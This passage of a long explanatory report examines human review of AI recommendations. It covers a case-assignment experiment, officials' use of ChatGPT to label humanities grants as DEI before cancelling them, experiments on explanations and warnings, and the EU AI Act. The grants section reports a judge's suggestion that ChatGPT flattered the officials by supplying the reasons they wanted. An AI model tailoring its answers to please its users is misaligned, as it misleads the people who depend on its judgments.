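The difference in completion rates is 6.3 percentage points, or 5.0 after adjusting for sector and the characteristics of the cases and analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León call the effect large relative to a completion rate of about 40% in the managers' group, but in their tables 40.4% is the rate for all cases. If the effect is real, the algorithm left about 42 more of its 833 cases unfinished at year's end than managers would have.

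The evidence for the effect is moderately strong. When Ferreira and Cermeño León repeatedly reshuffled which analysts counted as having the algorithm, a difference at least as large appeared by chance about 7% of the time. A 95% confidence interval based on their standard error runs from a loss of about 10 points to no difference. Before the cases went out, the agency also dropped more analysts' lists from the managers' group than from the algorithm's group, although the remaining groups had similar cases and staff.

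Managers knew things about their staff that the algorithm had no data on, such as who wrote well, who understood the case law in a particular industry and who was reliable under pressure. The agency had run the algorithm in June, before it hired 34 of the analysts, so some of the algorithm's lists were for people who had not yet been identified.

How managers match analysts to cases can affect whether work finishes on time. Suppose an experienced analyst needs 10 days for a complex case and 4 for a simple one, while a new analyst needs 30 and 5. Both cases are due in 20 days. If the experienced analyst takes the complex case, both finish on time, but if the new analyst takes it, the complex case finishes 10 days late. An algorithm that assumes every analyst needs the same time for a complex case cannot distinguish between these allocations.

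Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm largely ended that pattern. The drop in completed cases also seemed to come mainly from complex cases. The algorithm lowered their completion rate by about 9.5 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for simple cases. That difference could be due to chance, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

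Ferreira and Cermeño León see this as evidence of managers' tacit knowledge. But they measured experience by years of legal work, which the agency already had in its records. At least part of the problem may therefore have been that the agency left useful information out of the algorithm. Adding the analysts' experience might recover some of the loss without restoring the managers' full control. Knowledge of who writes well or copes under pressure would be much harder to include.

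Managers with discretion over assignments can overload a capable employee or favour a friend, and an even workload is valuable to staff even if it does not raise output. The experiment found no sign that the algorithm worked better in teams with more unequal workloads. The managers in the experiment may have had an unusually easy task, because they had fewer analysts than normal and could give each assignment more thought.

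The agency also tested having the algorithm suggest completion dates, which analysts were free to ignore. The researchers randomly chose which cases displayed a date. Cases with a date were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish on time, although this estimate is also consistent with almost no effect. The gain was 5.3 points for analysts whose managers had assigned their cases and 0.5 points for those working from the algorithm's lists. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the dates work better alongside a manager's judgment. This is plausible, but chance could easily produce the gap between the two groups.

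Part of the dates' effect may have been to change which cases analysts worked on first, rather than how many they finished. An analyst with one dated file and one undated file has a reason to start with the dated one, and the other may then be late. In the managers' group, analysts with a larger share of dated cases completed more cases overall. But managers chose who received the dated cases, and may have given more of them to their most productive staff.

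Although work was faster, neither the algorithm's assignments nor the suggested dates detectably changed the size of fines or how often firms appealed. The agency could observe these outcomes only for cases that had gone far enough. Managers also could not correct the algorithm's lists during the experiment. A trial in which they could move a complex case to a more experienced analyst would show whether the agency could keep the balanced workloads without losing the managers' knowledge.

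## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants in the United States

In early April 2025, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January, cancelled more than 1,400 grants for humanities research and education, worth over $100 million. They had used ChatGPT to help identify grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had told agencies to stop funding. Unlike managers choosing between job applicants, these officials knew roughly what outcome they wanted before they consulted an AI, so it is harder to tell how much ChatGPT's answers affected their decisions.

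The grants came from the federal National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In her opinion, she reconstructed how the grants were cancelled from emails, spreadsheets and depositions (sworn interviews before trial). The government had first given the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record, so without the lawsuit the grantees would probably never have learned about ChatGPT.

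### From a grant description to a spreadsheet

Expert panels, agency staff and an advisory council normally review an NEH application before the agency's chair decides. The agency almost never terminated a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grant.

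After the president's orders, NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021. They rated each grant's connection to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology" as high, medium, low or "N/A". Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination, but the review did not itself cancel any.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March, Wolfson sent them the staff ratings.

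Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that staff had rated N/A. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, reports that he submitted 1,162 descriptions with the same question, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (ACLS, 2026). He told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He gave it only the short descriptions in the agency's spreadsheet, not the applications or the experts' reviews.

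These are four of the answers:

| Project | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | Yes | It "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| *How the City Became Plastic*, a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes | Yes | The industry "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" |
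| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | The project aims to "uplift and recognize" their contributions |
| Discussions of war literature with veterans and others in West Texas | No | It "focuses on veterans" |

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what the officials wanted and supplied reasons to please them. The opinion cites no direct evidence of this, and the model answered "No" to some descriptions. The wording of the prompt alone may explain many of the weak answers, because almost any project about people and their history relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion. But it does not explain the answer about plastics. That answer also ran to nearly 180 characters and used the phrase "this description", which the prompt had told ChatGPT to avoid.

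Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into spreadsheets with one column for whether a grant involved DEI and another headed "DEI Rationale". ACLS reports that he also marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI. A cautious staff rating could therefore have the same effect as a "Yes" from ChatGPT.

### Who checked, who decided and who signed

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". But neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox read the descriptions but did not look at applications or project websites.

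McDonald received the spreadsheets without knowing that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he noticed that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was "no justification for canceling" a project if its rationale showed no DEI component. In the same email he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

The day before, Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and asked whether he still wanted to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

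Fox sent the termination notices from an address outside the agency. McDonald's part was to let DOGE staff type his signature on them. The version quoted in the ruling cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. Grantees therefore received no reason specific to their own projects that they could dispute.

Human review failed here for a different reason than it did with Skitka's students, who probably did not check their instruments. McDonald caught some of the wrong recommendations, but catching errors makes no difference if someone else can reject every correction. He asked DOGE to spare only the grants whose rationales failed by their own standards, and he did not withhold his signature from the rest.

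### The three grounds of the ruling

McMahon held first that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power to award them to the NEH's chair and gave DOGE no power over them. The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon found this impossible to reconcile with McDonald's email to Fox. McDonald also could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory".

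The second ground was free speech. The government can choose its own message and need not subsidise others', but it may not withdraw a benefit from private speakers because it dislikes their viewpoint. NEH grants pay for private speech, since grantees own their work and can state that it does not represent the agency's views. McMahon held that DOGE had punished grantees for a perceived DEI viewpoint and a perceived association with the Biden administration.

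The government relied on earlier cases in which the Supreme Court had allowed limits on what public money could fund. McMahon answered that Congress had authorised those limits, whereas it had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity. Many of the labels were wrong, but even a grantee whose history of plastics had nothing to do with DEI suffered the same violation, because DOGE acted on what it believed the project expressed. An agency therefore cannot defend this kind of decision by showing that its AI made a mistake.

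The third ground was equal protection. Fox's keywords and many of ChatGPT's rationales singled out projects by race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. Asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, Fox replied, "It's focused on a singular race." The government denied classifying grants by protected characteristics, and argued that it needed only a rational basis for the cancellations, such as rewarding merit or reducing waste. McMahon found that they failed even that lenient test. The two veterans' projects illustrate why, since the clearest difference between them was that one concerned Chinese Americans.

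This ground may be the easiest to attack on appeal. The labels described what a project studied, not who received the money, so a White historian of Black life could lose a grant just as a Black historian could. The free speech ruling avoids this problem because it protects what grantees say.

### Can officials blame the model?

McMahon understood the government to be arguing that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. The government's brief had said that Fox used the tool only to bring out context and "inform DEI rationale". McMahon compared blaming ChatGPT to using a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to the excuse of lawyers who file briefs with citations that an AI invented. Courts punish those lawyers even when they blame the software.

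DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers. McMahon held that once the government uses an AI's classifications in an official decision, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Fox admitted that he had done nothing to make sure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race. McMahon's principle would presumably also apply to a risk score bought from a vendor, at least where officials adopt it without checking.

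The ruling does not forbid agencies to sort grants with AI, and it sets no standard for how carefully officials must check the output. The plaintiffs had also claimed that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. That claim was more relevant to how carefully officials must check AI output, but McMahon left it undecided because recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether district courts could hear such claims about grants. An agency that used an equally careless prompt for a lawful purpose would need guidance from other sources, such as the federal rules on agencies' use of AI.

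### The appeal

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds, but she did not require it to pay the money immediately. That limit is connected to the government's main procedural argument that a dispute over cancelled grants is a contract dispute and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally cannot order officials to reverse an unlawful decision. McMahon kept the case because the plaintiffs based their claims on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's power, not on their grant agreements.

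The case is now before the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, says on its case page, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, that the court is considering the equal protection question. The scholarly associations' own appeal, over closed NEH offices and programmes, was due for argument on 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026).

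Judges in two other appeals courts have responded differently to similar disputes. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that First Circuit judges seemed sceptical in October when the government made the same argument about contracts in a case over nearly $2.7 billion in research grants. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that Seventh Circuit judges questioned whether cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants were viewpoint discrimination. Neither court's view would bind the Second Circuit.

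### Did ChatGPT choose the grants or justify the cuts?

Parts of the record suggest that officials used ChatGPT to choose which grants to terminate. Fox testified that the second review was meant to "isolate" more grants to terminate, beyond those the agency's staff had flagged. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep. Some of the choices are also hard to explain otherwise, because an official looking for DEI without software would be unlikely to pick out a history of plastics or recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, both of which ChatGPT labelled as DEI.

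Other evidence suggests that ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons for cuts that DOGE already wanted. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" and wrote that the remaining $322 million could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". DOGE went ahead even after McDonald pointed out that some rationales showed no link to DEI. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the plaintiffs also alleged that the administration wanted the money for a proposed "National Garden of American Heroes".

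The numbers of cancelled and surviving grants give a rough idea of how much the labels mattered. DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McMahon counted 1,057 cancelled grants with a DEI label from staff ratings or ChatGPT.

| | Cancelled | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| DEI label | 1,057 | 0 |
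| No DEI label | about 420 | about 40 |

Even without a label, a grant had about a 91% chance of cancellation (420 out of 460). If the labelled grants had been cancelled at the same rate, about 965 would have lost their funding anyway, and the label would have caused about 90 cancellations. This is only an approximation, because the counts come from different court documents and the claim that no labelled grant was spared rests on Cavanaugh's testimony. The true effect could be smaller, because DOGE probably already disliked the labelled grants more. It could also be much larger if DOGE would have cancelled fewer grants without a quick way to produce reasons for each one.

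ChatGPT most plausibly did both, at different times. Wolfson testified that DOGE's review at first seemed to be about DEI, but that Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear they wanted to cancel anything that did not fit the administration's priorities. As the review's target widened to nearly every grant, a "No" from ChatGPT would have offered less and less protection. The record of their motives may be incomplete, because the officials also used the messaging app Signal, where some messages were automatically deleted. Fox and Cavanaugh testified that they used it mostly for logistics and brief updates. McMahon declined to penalise the government for the loss because she found no proof that anyone had meant to destroy evidence.

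### Over-reliance and cover

An official who over-relies on an AI accepts its wrong answers and would have decided differently if the AI had answered differently. An official who uses an AI as cover would have made the same decision anyway, and wants the output as a justification or as something to blame. Both may approve a wrong recommendation without reading it, so approvals alone cannot distinguish them. But if the AI recommends keeping a grant that the official wants to cancel, one who over-relies on it will keep the grant, while one who wants cover will find another reason to cancel it.

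By that test, cover explains most of the cancellations better, since DOGE cancelled about nine in ten of the grants that had no DEI label. But the careless rationales also suggest over-reliance. An official who wanted a convincing excuse would have read the rationale about plastics and replaced it. Fox apparently trusted ChatGPT to produce adequate reasons, even if he did not need its advice to cancel the grants.

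Fox also did not use the AI's reputation to justify the rationales, because he never told McDonald that they came from ChatGPT. The government first pointed to the software in court, to avoid responsibility for the labels.

An agency can reduce over-reliance by defining its terms, giving the model the full application and having someone read the answers. Those steps would do little to stop officials from using the model as cover for decisions they have already made, and a more capable model could make that problem worse. McDonald objected to some of the rationales because they were visibly weak, and he might have accepted the same cancellations if the rationales had been better written.

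## Experiments on explanations, warnings and making reviewers decide first

McDonald could tell that some of ChatGPT's rationales were wrong just by reading them. Many wrong recommendations look no different from right ones, and a reviewer finds them only by going back to the file. Whether that is worth the reviewer's time depends on four things: the chance that the recommendation is wrong ($q$), the chance that checking would reveal the error ($d$), what the reviewer loses if an error gets through ($L$), and the effort of checking ($k$). A reviewer gains from checking when

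$$q \times d \times L > k$$

Suppose a benefits officer needs 2 minutes to check a file, and checking catches 60% of errors. The officer spends 50 minutes on complaints and rework for each error that gets through. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, checking saves an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × 50 = 3 minutes per file, so it is worth the 2 minutes. If the agency buys a better system that is wrong 5% of the time, checking saves only 1.5 minutes, less than it takes, so the officer stops checking. Wrong decisions then rise from 4 to 5 in every 100, so the better system leads to worse decisions, as with Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

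The officer also usually loses less from a wrong refusal than the claimant does. In this example, checking saves the officer time only if the system is wrong more than 6.7% of the time. If a wrong refusal harms the claimant as much as losing 500 minutes of work, checking is worthwhile for the public at any error rate above about 0.7%. Between those two rates, a sensible officer saves time by not checking, and claimants are harmed by errors that checking could have caught.

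People do not calculate this precisely. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's reliability, which should have made them check more, but they still missed its errors. The formula also leaves out correct recommendations that a reviewer overrides. It is still useful for comparing safeguards, because each one has to change at least one of the four terms.

### Effort, pay and knowledge

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied several of these conditions in an experiment with 2,784 online crowdworkers. They checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. In fact, the researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted errors in some of them. Participants corrected fewer suggestions when corrections took more effort.

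Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type made fewer corrections. This fits the model, because if correcting an error takes effort $c$, the reviewer gains only $L - c$ by finding it. A 20-minute form for each override would reduce the benefits officer's gain from 3 minutes to 1.8, and checking would no longer be worthwhile.

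However, the people who had to do the extra typing also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. An agency that requires a written justification for every override should therefore expect fewer overrides of both correct and incorrect figures. That is good if rejecting a correct figure does more harm than accepting an incorrect one.

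Offering a bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect, but the bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants, or about 7.5 pence per person on average. The result is weak evidence about officials whose careers could suffer from a serious mistake.

Reviewers' knowledge mattered far more. They corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, they corrected only 31%, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. For errors like these, choosing reviewers who know the rules is probably more useful than making reviewers try harder.

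### Written reasons for a recommendation

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers by showing why the system recommended something. In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 47 trained tutors, who were 22 years old on average, and 48 people from an online panel. Participants read tutors' praise for a student and judged whether it was effective. In the training material, effective praise meant, for example, praising effort instead of ability.

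Everyone worked through 20 responses in each of five conditions. They saw no AI, the AI's verdict alone, or the verdict with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers selected the items so that the AI was wrong on 4 of every 20. These are the trained tutors' results:

| What tutors saw | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Overall accuracy | Seconds per item |
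|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 25% | 70% | 6.7 |
| Verdict only | 66% | 21% | 70% | 5.9 |
| Verdict and reasons | 75% | 16% | 73% | 10.3 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 20% | 71% | 11.1 |
| All three | 72% | 16% | 73% | 11.9 |

The first row shows how tutors did on the same kinds of items without seeing the AI's verdict. They got 52% of the AI's problem items wrong, no better than guessing, so only the increase above that rate is due to the AI.

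In both groups, written reasons made people agree with the AI significantly more often, whether it was right or wrong. Per 100 items, 20 of which had wrong AI verdicts, the tutors' errors from following the AI rose from about 13 to 15, while their errors from rejecting good advice fell from 16.5 to 12.5. The small net gain could easily be due to chance, and tutors spent 75% more time per item. The gain came from rejecting less good advice, as tutors caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. A tutor who accepted every verdict would have made 20 errors, fewer than tutors made in any condition.

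Expertise did not help either. Without AI, tutors and online recruits were about equally accurate. When shown only the AI's verdict, the tutors followed wrong advice less often than the recruits (66% against 76%) but rejected correct advice more often (21% against 13%). Because the AI was right four times out of five, relying on it less tended to make the tutors less accurate.

Experiments have often found that people with AI do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and combining the two improved performance where people were better than the AI to begin with.

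### How fluent reasons discouraged useful overrides

An AI's reasons can also lead people to abandon a judgment better than the AI's. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. Seventy-two of the screeners were MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. Each screener worked in two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with about 200 words of reasons.

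Screeners without AI agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of decisions. Agreement rose to 73% when screeners saw only its recommendation and 75% when they also saw its reasons. The reasons made more difference when the AI rejected an entry on a subjective ground, such as not being good enough to deserve a judge's time. Screeners rejected 24% of these entries without AI, 44% when they saw only the recommendation and 56% when they also saw the reasons. When the ground was factual, such as having no prototype, the reasons had no detectable effect.

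Lane and colleagues then compared the screeners' choices with the views of outside judges. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) says that, in the latest version of the study, reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. That version concludes that the reasons "suppress productive overrides", cases where a person correctly rejects bad advice. The conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that AI recommendations improved on unaided screening with or without reasons, while the other two versions found an improvement only without reasons. In all three, adding reasons brought no improvement over the recommendation alone.

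Wright wrongly describes all 228 participants as experienced, but the extra deference on subjective grounds was similar among experts and students, so experience in the field apparently did not reduce it.

Persuasion may not be the only cause. Screeners had a 2.5-minute countdown for each entry and took about as long in every condition, so reading the reasons left them less time for the entry itself. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word rationale takes 50 seconds to read, a third of the time allowed. Officials with a daily quota would also have less time for each case if they read the reasons, even if they found them unconvincing.

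Similarly, the small eye-tracking study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be checking. But the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted, and three participants never noticed them.

### When an explanation makes an error visible

Suppose an AI recommends refusing a benefit because it misread a payslip for €2,400 as €4,200. If the explanation shows the AI's figure next to an image of the payslip, checking is easier and more likely to succeed, because the officer can spot the mistake in seconds. If the explanation is a paragraph about "earnings inconsistent with eligibility", the error is as hard to find as before, and the confident wording may make an error seem less likely, which lowers the officer's estimate of $q$ without changing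 the real $q$.

Pointing reviewers to the evidence does not always help them. The highlighting in Chen and colleagues' experiment did not significantly increase over-reliance, but it didn't help tutors catch errors either. It marked the phrases that the AI had classified as good praise, which was of little use to tutors looking for what the AI had overlooked.

Clearer text also doesn't necessarily lead to more agreement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes experiments by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn technical explanations into stories. People found the stories more convincing than the technical versions alone in at least 90% of cases. For one type of explanation, people also understood the system much better, but they did not agree with the system more often. A designer could therefore test both whether an explanation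 helps people understand a model and whether it makes them more likely to follow it.

Explanations can lead reviewers to override an AI when they expose a specific fault. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The European bankers and recruiters similarly put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. Optional explanations are a weak safeguard against discrimination if an agency rewards staff only for speed or savings.

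Some researchers have proposed showing people the evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that this did not improve decisions compared with other kinds of AI support or no AI. About 56% of participants who saw a recommendation without an explanation outperformed the AI, compared with 44% of those who had no help. Every group that got explanations was slower than these two groups.

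### Warnings about errors and responsibility

Warnings are very easy to add, and one experiment suggests that their content matters. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, 90% of them students, to play human resources professionals. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two of the ten, who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by clicking on an applicant's details.

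One group read only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and was told to check all relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment and explain their reasoning afterwards.

The people warned about errors checked more than those given basic instructions, but the people told about their responsibility did not. That group did report feeling more responsible than the others, so the message had registered. But a reviewer who feels responsible and still assumes the system is right has little reason to check. In terms of the model, raising people's estimate of $q$ worked better than trying to raise $L$.

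People who opened more of the detailed pages also chose more suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Conscientious people may both check more and choose better, so this does not prove that extra checking caused the better choices.

Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier flight-simulation study in which making people responsible for their performance did reduce automation bias. The two results may differ because a legal notice is a weak way to make people responsible. A student who expects to fill in a questionnaire has less to lose from a mistake than an official who expects it to be exposed on appeal.

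The warning was also true, since 30% of the ratings were wrong. Officials who see the same warning on a system that is wrong 1% of the time may look for errors for a week, find none and reasonably stop checking.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who record their own judgment first have already read the file. Comparing their answer with the AI's then takes little extra effort, and they can see where to look again if the two differ.

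Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, 218 of whom remained in the main analysis. For each classroom scenario, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading AI advice was to call on pupils at random, on the assumption that the silence showed a lack of engagement. An answer counted as right only if both the plan and the reason matched an expert panel's.

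| | Decided first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The trainees who saw the AI first were also asked to reread the scenario and reconsider before giving a final answer, but this evidently did not work as well as having trainees think the scenario through before seeing the AI.

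A third group saw no advice. When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it first did worse than this group, while those who decided first did about as well. With good advice, both AI groups did better than the third group. Deciding first therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm and kept much of the benefit.

Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, so it is uncertain how useful deciding first would be with an accurate AI. Deciding first raised accuracy by 16.2 percentage points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by 1 point when the advice was good. On those figures, it improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the 1-point estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the data are also consistent with a 12-point loss, in which case the AI would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time for deciding first to improve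 accuracy. A loss is plausible because people may be slow to give up an answer they have committed to, even for a better one.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found less benefit from delaying advice. People compared faces and saw the AI's advice either immediately or only after they had engaged with the task. None of the delays significantly improved overall performance. In one version, people could choose whether to ask for advice. Those who asked were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, than people who saw it automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Giving advice only on request may therefore offer little protection in difficult cases.

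Making reviewers decide first also loses much of the time an AI would save, because they have to assess every case in full. An agency could limit the extra work by requiring it only for a random share of files and for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong.

### Planted errors and training

Planting wrong recommendations among reviewers' files can measure how many errors reviewers catch and also give them a reason to keep looking when real errors are rare. This extends the seeding that English exam boards use.

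If the benefits officer in the earlier example uses a system that is wrong 2% of the time, checking saves 0.6 minutes per file but takes 2 minutes. If the agency plants errors in 5% of the files, about 7% of all recommendations are wrong, and checking saves slightly over 2 minutes. This works only if missing a planted error loses the officer as much time as missing a real one, for example through an hour of retraining. The agency must also remove any planted error the officer misses before it affects a claimant.

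The catch rate is a rough measure unless there are many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50, the rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. That is precise enough to show that a whole office has stopped checking, but not to rank its staff.

Exposure to errors does not automatically make people more vigilant. Beck and colleagues gave half their participants three wrong suggestions at the start and the other half three right ones, and found no meaningful difference in how well the two groups checked the remaining suggestions. People who fail to notice an error presumably learn nothing from it. A reviewer who misses a planted error should therefore see it afterwards, with the evidence that would have revealed it.

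Older studies of training support this. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments with simulated process control in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training later relied on it less. In a flight simulation, people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than those who had only been prompted to verify it. In the same study, crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals, so adding a second reviewer who sees the same recommendation may not help much.

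Reviewers who are more suspicious of AI recommendations tend to reject correct ones too. A training exercise should therefore include both correct and incorrect recommendations, and trainers should record how often staff override each kind.

### Testing safeguards on public staff

None of these experiments tested a safeguard on public staff making real decisions. The MIT Solve staff and judges came closest to doing their own jobs, but they worked for or with a private university's programme. Selten and colleagues tested explanations on serving Dutch police officers, but with hypothetical crimes. The evidence for warnings and for making reviewers decide first comes mostly from students, who have no backlog of cases and will never meet the people their choices affect.

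An agency could run a trial by randomly choosing the files on which staff must decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. If deciding first raised the share of wrong recommendations that staff catch from 40% to 50%, the agency would need about 390 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and more if reviewers differ greatly from one another. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, each group would need roughly 7,800 files, and someone would have to establish which recommendations were wrong. Using planted errors would take much less work, because the agency would need only about 390 per group and would already know the right answers.

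## Laws that require human review and explanation

Many governments now require a person to review AI recommendations in important public decisions, but they rarely require evidence that the review catches errors. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has some of the most detailed rules. They would apply, for example, to a public secondary school that uses one AI tool to suggest marks for essays and another to rank applicants. Under the Act, the company that develops each tool is its provider and the school is its deployer.

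### Which school tools count as high-risk

The Act's rules on human oversight cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online text, a tool is normally high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment and public benefits, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

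The education entries cover tools for admitting pupils, evaluating their learning, judging which level of education suits them, and detecting cheating during tests. The employment entries cover recruiting, promoting, dismissing and evaluating workers, so the school would face the same duties if it used AI to shortlist teachers. They also cover assigning tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An algorithm like Peru's, which assumed that every analyst needed the same time for a case, might fall outside this entry, while a better version that accounted for their experience might be covered.

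A provider can treat a listed tool as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The tool must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A tool that profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their performance or behaviour, never qualifies for this exception. Providers judge for themselves whether a tool qualifies, but they must document their reasoning and register the tool.

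The Commission was due to publish guidelines on these rules by February 2026 and released *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. Its page of examples for schools, the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, includes these:

| What the tool does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Proposes marks for tests that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
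| Writes progress reports that teachers later use in final grades | High-risk |
| Calculates the average of marks a pupil already has | Exempt as a procedural task |
| Flags teachers whose marking departs from their usual pattern | Exempt as pattern detection |
| Corrects a pupil's pronunciation, with no effect on grades | Not on the list |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | Not on the list |

The school's marking tool would be high-risk even though a teacher enters the final mark. Its admissions tool would also be high-risk, because its ranking can influence whom the school admits.

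However, some of the systems that harmed people in earlier cases would probably not be high-risk. The Commission leaves out plagiarism checks because pupils write homework without supervision, and the same reasoning would seem to exclude the AI-writing detector at Australian Catholic University. It also leaves out tools that monitor behaviour in corridors and canteens, unless they identify people biometrically, so the education entries would not cover a gun alarm like the one at Kenwood High School. The Dutch student finance formula might not be AI in the legal sense, because people wrote all its rules.

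One of the draft exemptions is hard to defend. If a supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI to confirm it, the Commission treats the AI as improving "a previously completed human activity". But the supervisor has not yet reached a decision, and may open a formal investigation because of the AI's report. People are also likely to be convinced by a report that agrees with what they already suspect.

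### What the school and its teachers must do

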